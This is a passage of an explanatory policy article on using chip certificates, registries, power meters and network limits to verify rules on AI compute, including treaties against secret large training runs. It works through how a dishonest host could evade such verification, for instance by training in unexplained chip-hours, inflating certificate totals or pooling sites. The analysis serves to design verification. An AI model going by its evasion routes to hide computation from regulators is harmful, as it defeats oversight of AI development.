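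China has also objected to the controls that tracking would help enforce. On 17 November 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the new American measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

A registry that relied only on Nvidia's certificates would give the United States considerable power over other countries' records. The US government could press Nvidia to certify keys for chips that do not exist, or to revoke the identity of a genuine chip, which would make an honest host look like a smuggler.

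A shared root of trust would reduce this power. When a chip arrived in Norway, for example, an international body could inspect it and sign a second certificate for its key. If the registry's rules required both signatures, Nvidia alone could not register chips that don't exist, and a revocation by Nvidia could trigger an inquiry instead of deciding the chip's status.

A second certificate would not help if Nvidia had kept a copy of the chip's secret key when it made the chip. To guard against that, the parties would need a separate signing device from another supplier, fixed to the GPU inside a tamper-evident case. The cost would be hard to justify for ordinary export controls, but rival states might accept it as part of a treaty.

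A rival asked to register its own chips would probably also insist on equal treatment, with American data centres in the registry too. The June text of the Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the United States, which is reasonable for a law against smuggling but would not meet that demand.

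## Which rules on AI computing can rest on such certificates?

A regulator can use a registry to find out where GPUs are, but many proposed rules on AI computing concern what the GPUs do. An inference certificate is most useful for rules about an output that somebody presents, and almost useless for rules that cover everything a chip did.

If Norway required its ministries to use only summaries computed on registered chips in Norway, the at-most claim would be enough to support the rule. The host seals only some of its work, but a ministry could reject any summary that arrived without a certificate.

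Now suppose the rule said that a host must not secretly train a large model. The host could present thousands of valid certificates and still train the model on other chips or at other times. To enforce this rule with certificates, the regulator would have to show that the chips were too busy with declared work to do anything else. That requires an actual-use claim that states an amount, for nearly every hour of every chip.

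| Rule | What the evidence must show | What an at-most certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries may use only answers from licensed chips | No unlicensed chip worked on this answer | Enough, with a list of licensed chips |
| The answer must be computed in Norway | No hardware abroad worked on this answer | Enough, if the location evidence is precise |
| No answer may take more than a set amount of computation | An upper limit on the work for this answer | Enough for a single session |
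| A host must give a partner country access to a particular model | That model produced the answers | Very little, because it does not identify the model |
| A company may own at most 10,000 AI chips | How many chips the company owns | Almost nothing |
| Registered chips must be busy with declared work | A lower limit on each chip's declared work | Only an upper limit |
| Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computation | What every chip did for months | Almost nothing |

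Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a cap on chip ownership requires no evidence about how the chips are used. A verifier only has to collect declarations of ownership and check that nobody is hiding chips.

The rule about computation per answer is hypothetical. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes in the study of inference-time rules that this threshold ignores inference, and gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computation on each question. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why regulators may eventually want to limit inference too.

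If the limit were 10¹⁸ operations per answer, a certificate for one H100 and one minute would satisfy it, since even the cautious ceiling for that session is 2.4 × 10¹⁷. But a host could divide a hard question among ten such machines and get ten valid certificates with a combined ceiling above the limit. The regulator would have to add up the certificates for the same question, but nothing in the certificates identifies which question they belong to.

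### One day's accounts for 1,000 chips

A host with 1,000 registered H100s has 24,000 chip-hours in a day. Suppose its certificates cover 15,000 of them, and the host says that during the other 9,000 the chips were idle, under repair or serving customers who did not ask for certificates. This explanation is plausible, but the certificates provide no evidence for it.

The host could do a lot of training in that time. Gloria Z uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a GPU, which is close to the H100's peak. At that rate, the unexplained time is enough for:

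9,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 3.2 × 10²² operations

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. With 9,000 chip-hours available a day, the host would reach it in 31 days at peak speed. According to Baker and colleagues, well-run training reaches about half of peak speed, so two months is more realistic.

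The regulator also can't assume that the 15,000 covered hours included no secret training. An H100 in a sealed session might be idle or training another model. The seal makes such training awkward, because the chip can't receive results from chips outside the session until it ends. But a session may last only seconds, and the chips could exchange results between sessions.

So the regulator cannot subtract 15,000 from 24,000. The certificates set an upper limit on how much declared work the chips did, but no lower limit above zero. On this evidence alone, all 24,000 chip-hours could have gone into secret training.

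According to Scher and Thiergart, a data centre would eventually have to show that, after subtracting all the verified work, too few chip-hours remain for a violation. An H100 running at peak speed takes about 278,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. To stay below a threshold of that size for a year, the host could leave only about 760 chip-hours a day unverified, or 3% of its total. With a threshold of 10²⁵, like the EU's, it could leave ten times as many.

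The permitted share is smaller for larger hosts. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. Hosts could also pool their unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. A regulator may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres and set one allowance for all of them.

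### Work the host does not present

The host decides which work to seal, so flawless certificates for 15,000 chip-hours provide no information about the other 9,000. This is one part of a larger problem that Baker and colleagues divide into four tasks. A verifier has to establish that:

- the host did its declared work as declared
- the declared work follows the rules
- known data centres did no large undeclared work
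- nobody has a large hidden data centre

The certificates contribute mainly to the first task, and the 9,000 hours belong to the third. A host that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so doing one task very well doesn't compensate for neglecting another. The host can also split a violation across tasks, doing some secret work in a known data centre and some in a hidden one.

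Complete logs would prevent the host from discarding inconvenient certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count the certificates it has issued and sign that count, together with a nonce, when the verifier asks. If the chips report 6,750,000 certificates and the host hands over 6,749,000, the verifier knows that 1,000 are missing. Restarting the machine would erase a count kept in ordinary memory, so the chip needs a persistent counter that can only increase, or the verifier needs proof that the chip never lost power.

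Storing the certificates would be easy. If each covers one chip for eight seconds and takes up two kilobytes, 15,000 chip-hours a day would produce 6.75 million certificates, or 13.5 gigabytes.

But the count would not include work that the host never sealed. Counting that work too would require a chip that refuses to run anything without creating a record. Unlike Noema's voluntary scheme, one version that Baker and colleagues discuss would disable some of a chip's functions unless the chip regularly received confirmation that its records had arrived.

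Random inspection can test whether a log is complete. In a method that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, where an auditor picks packets at random. The host must show that each chosen packet belongs to a workload it has already logged, then reproduce the result. The host must commit to its log before the auditor chooses. Otherwise it could change its behavior once it knows which requests the auditor will check, as Baker and colleagues warn about live sampling.

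Recomputation requires the host to keep its customers' prompts for a while. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this data costs on the order of 0.01% as much as running a large model on it, so the main objection is confidentiality. They suggest deleting the data within days. The verifier could also use hashes to choose a sample of prompts without seeing them, and the host would keep only that sample.

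A gateway at the edge of the data centre could still miss training on data that is already inside. To detect that training, inspectors would have to check the chips themselves. If 100 of the 1,000 chips were training a secret model, checking 30 chips at random would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. This assumes that an inspector can recognise training when the host's code is secret, and before the host stops the job.

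### Power and network traffic

Electricity meters provide evidence that doesn't depend on the host's software. Baker and colleagues suggest putting one on the power supply to each server to count the hours in which its chips were active. The meters would be most useful for checking the host's claim that its chips were idle. If the readings show that the chips were idle for 8,000 of the 9,000 unexplained hours, only 1,000 still need an explanation. Inspectors would have to protect the meters against tampering and look for hidden power cables.

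Power use reveals much less about what a busy chip is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for rough detection of large computations, but reports that no published study measures how often it would misclassify other work as AI training. Climate simulations, for example, also use a lot of power for a long time.

Adding other measurements makes it easier to recognise training. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Even if the errors were spread evenly over the chip-hours, a 5% error rate would exceed the 3% that the host in the example could leave unexplained. No one has systematically tested such classifiers against hosts that disguise training as something else.

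A regulator could also ask whether the host's explanation makes commercial sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the network than to interpret its traffic. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough for text questions and answers, but not for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. This would probably take only minor changes to existing technology, and the host would not have to reveal its code.

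With such a limit, the regulator would no longer have to account for every chip-hour, because the chips could not efficiently join a larger training run. However, 128 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would still reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about 90 days. Reaching 10²⁵ would take them two and a half years, so groups of this size suit the higher threshold much better.

### Adding up certificates

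The figure of 15,000 covered hours could be too high. Suppose 32 customers share an eight-second batch on one H100, and each receives a certificate that names the chip and the eight seconds. Adding up the certificates gives 256 chip-seconds, although the chip was sealed for only eight seconds. If all the host's certificates came from batches like this, the true total would be about 470 chip-hours.

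The regulator can fix this by merging overlapping sessions on the same chip. If one certificate covers 09:14:02 to 09:14:10 and another covers 09:14:06 to 09:14:14, the chip was sealed for 12 seconds, not 16. If the certificates use a new pseudonym each time, only the registry can merge them. If two machines report the same chip at the same moment, the regulator should investigate instead of merging, because somebody may have copied the chip's key.

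The merged total still includes unused hardware. A machine with eight H100s that is sealed for an hour adds eight chip-hours, even if seven of the chips were idle throughout. The total is therefore only an upper limit on how much the chips worked during sealed sessions.

A regulator who wants to limit use can safely work with an overestimate. If a licence allows 10,000 chip-hours a day for a certain kind of sealed work, an inflated total might cause a false accusation, but it will not hide a violation in that work. An honest host would want a lower total and could get one by sealing small machines for short sessions.

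When a host has to account for its chips' time, overestimating the hours spent on declared work is dangerous because nobody investigates the hours credited to that work. A dishonest host benefits from an inflated figure, so the regulator needs one that is certain not to be too high.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to calculate such a figure. The verifier first confirms how many operations the declared work required, for example by recomputing a sample. It then divides that number by the number of operations an efficient host could complete in one chip-hour. Deciding what counts as efficient is difficult because AI chips run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak, depending on the work and the software.

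Suppose the declared work required 1.6 × 10²² operations. An H100 can do about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour at its peak rate of 989 trillion per second. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed efficiency.

| Assumed share of peak speed | Chip-hours credited to declared work | Chip-hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 19,000 |
| 50% | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| 30% | 15,000 | 9,000 |

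If the regulator assumed 50% efficiency and an honest host ran at 30%, the host would have to explain 6,000 hours that it had spent on declared work. If the regulator assumed 30% and the host had found a way to reach 50%, the host would have 6,000 hours for secret training. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency, based on the best that hosts can achieve in practice, and offer honest hosts technical help to reach it.

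A host can also exaggerate the number of operations it ran. It might claim to have answered the same question 1,000 times after computing the answer once, or submit code full of useless calculations that it never ran. Checks for duplicates can catch the repeated question. Useless calculations are harder to detect because a verifier would have to analyse the code.

Because of these uncertainties, unexplained hours are a reason to ask questions but don't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification. If necessary, it could then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, or impose partial penalties.

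### Are existing chips good enough?

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, for example, while trustworthy counters of a chip's operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years.

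The H100's existing counters could support domestic rules if the cloud companies cooperate. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

Ansari's later study of inference rates none of its 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. It rates 15 of them as building on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, but this means only that the technology exists, not that it can resist cheating. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

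Researchers disagree about how much existing chips can contribute. Baker and colleagues are sceptical, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for enclaves and secure start-up. They add that manufacturers have a reason to neglect security features, because these can slow a chip down or delay its release. They see advantages in moving the checks to separate devices, but accept that existing chips may turn out to be secure enough.

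Gloria Z is more hopeful, arguing that complex systems always have bugs, so a long list of them doesn't prove the approach is broken. AI companies already use enclaves to sell private services, so they have a commercial reason to fix the flaws. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot inspect the hardware.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take a position between these two. They expect states could use existing technology as an interim standard but would eventually need something stronger. One option is to give each device two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's chip, but both would have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

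Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might cheat. Ansari argues that governance hardware, like nuclear inspections, has to reveal tampering but doesn't have to prevent it. This standard is realistic for a regulator that can enter a data centre and fine its owner. Norway could plausibly use H100s for its rule about ministries' summaries, once somebody has built the seal and tested it against a dishonest host. Under a treaty between rivals, the chips' owner, its government and even the manufacturer might cheat together, so Baker and colleagues' caution seems more justified.

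Scher and Thiergart think states could begin with inspectors and cameras, without waiting for better chips. Most of the technical mechanisms they reviewed need years of research. In November 2024 they were more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG, the separate monitoring processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG's counting of operations as an idea without a working prototype.

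The measures that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready rely on people instead of hardware. Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A small, loyal team would be more likely to keep a training run secret, and such a team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.
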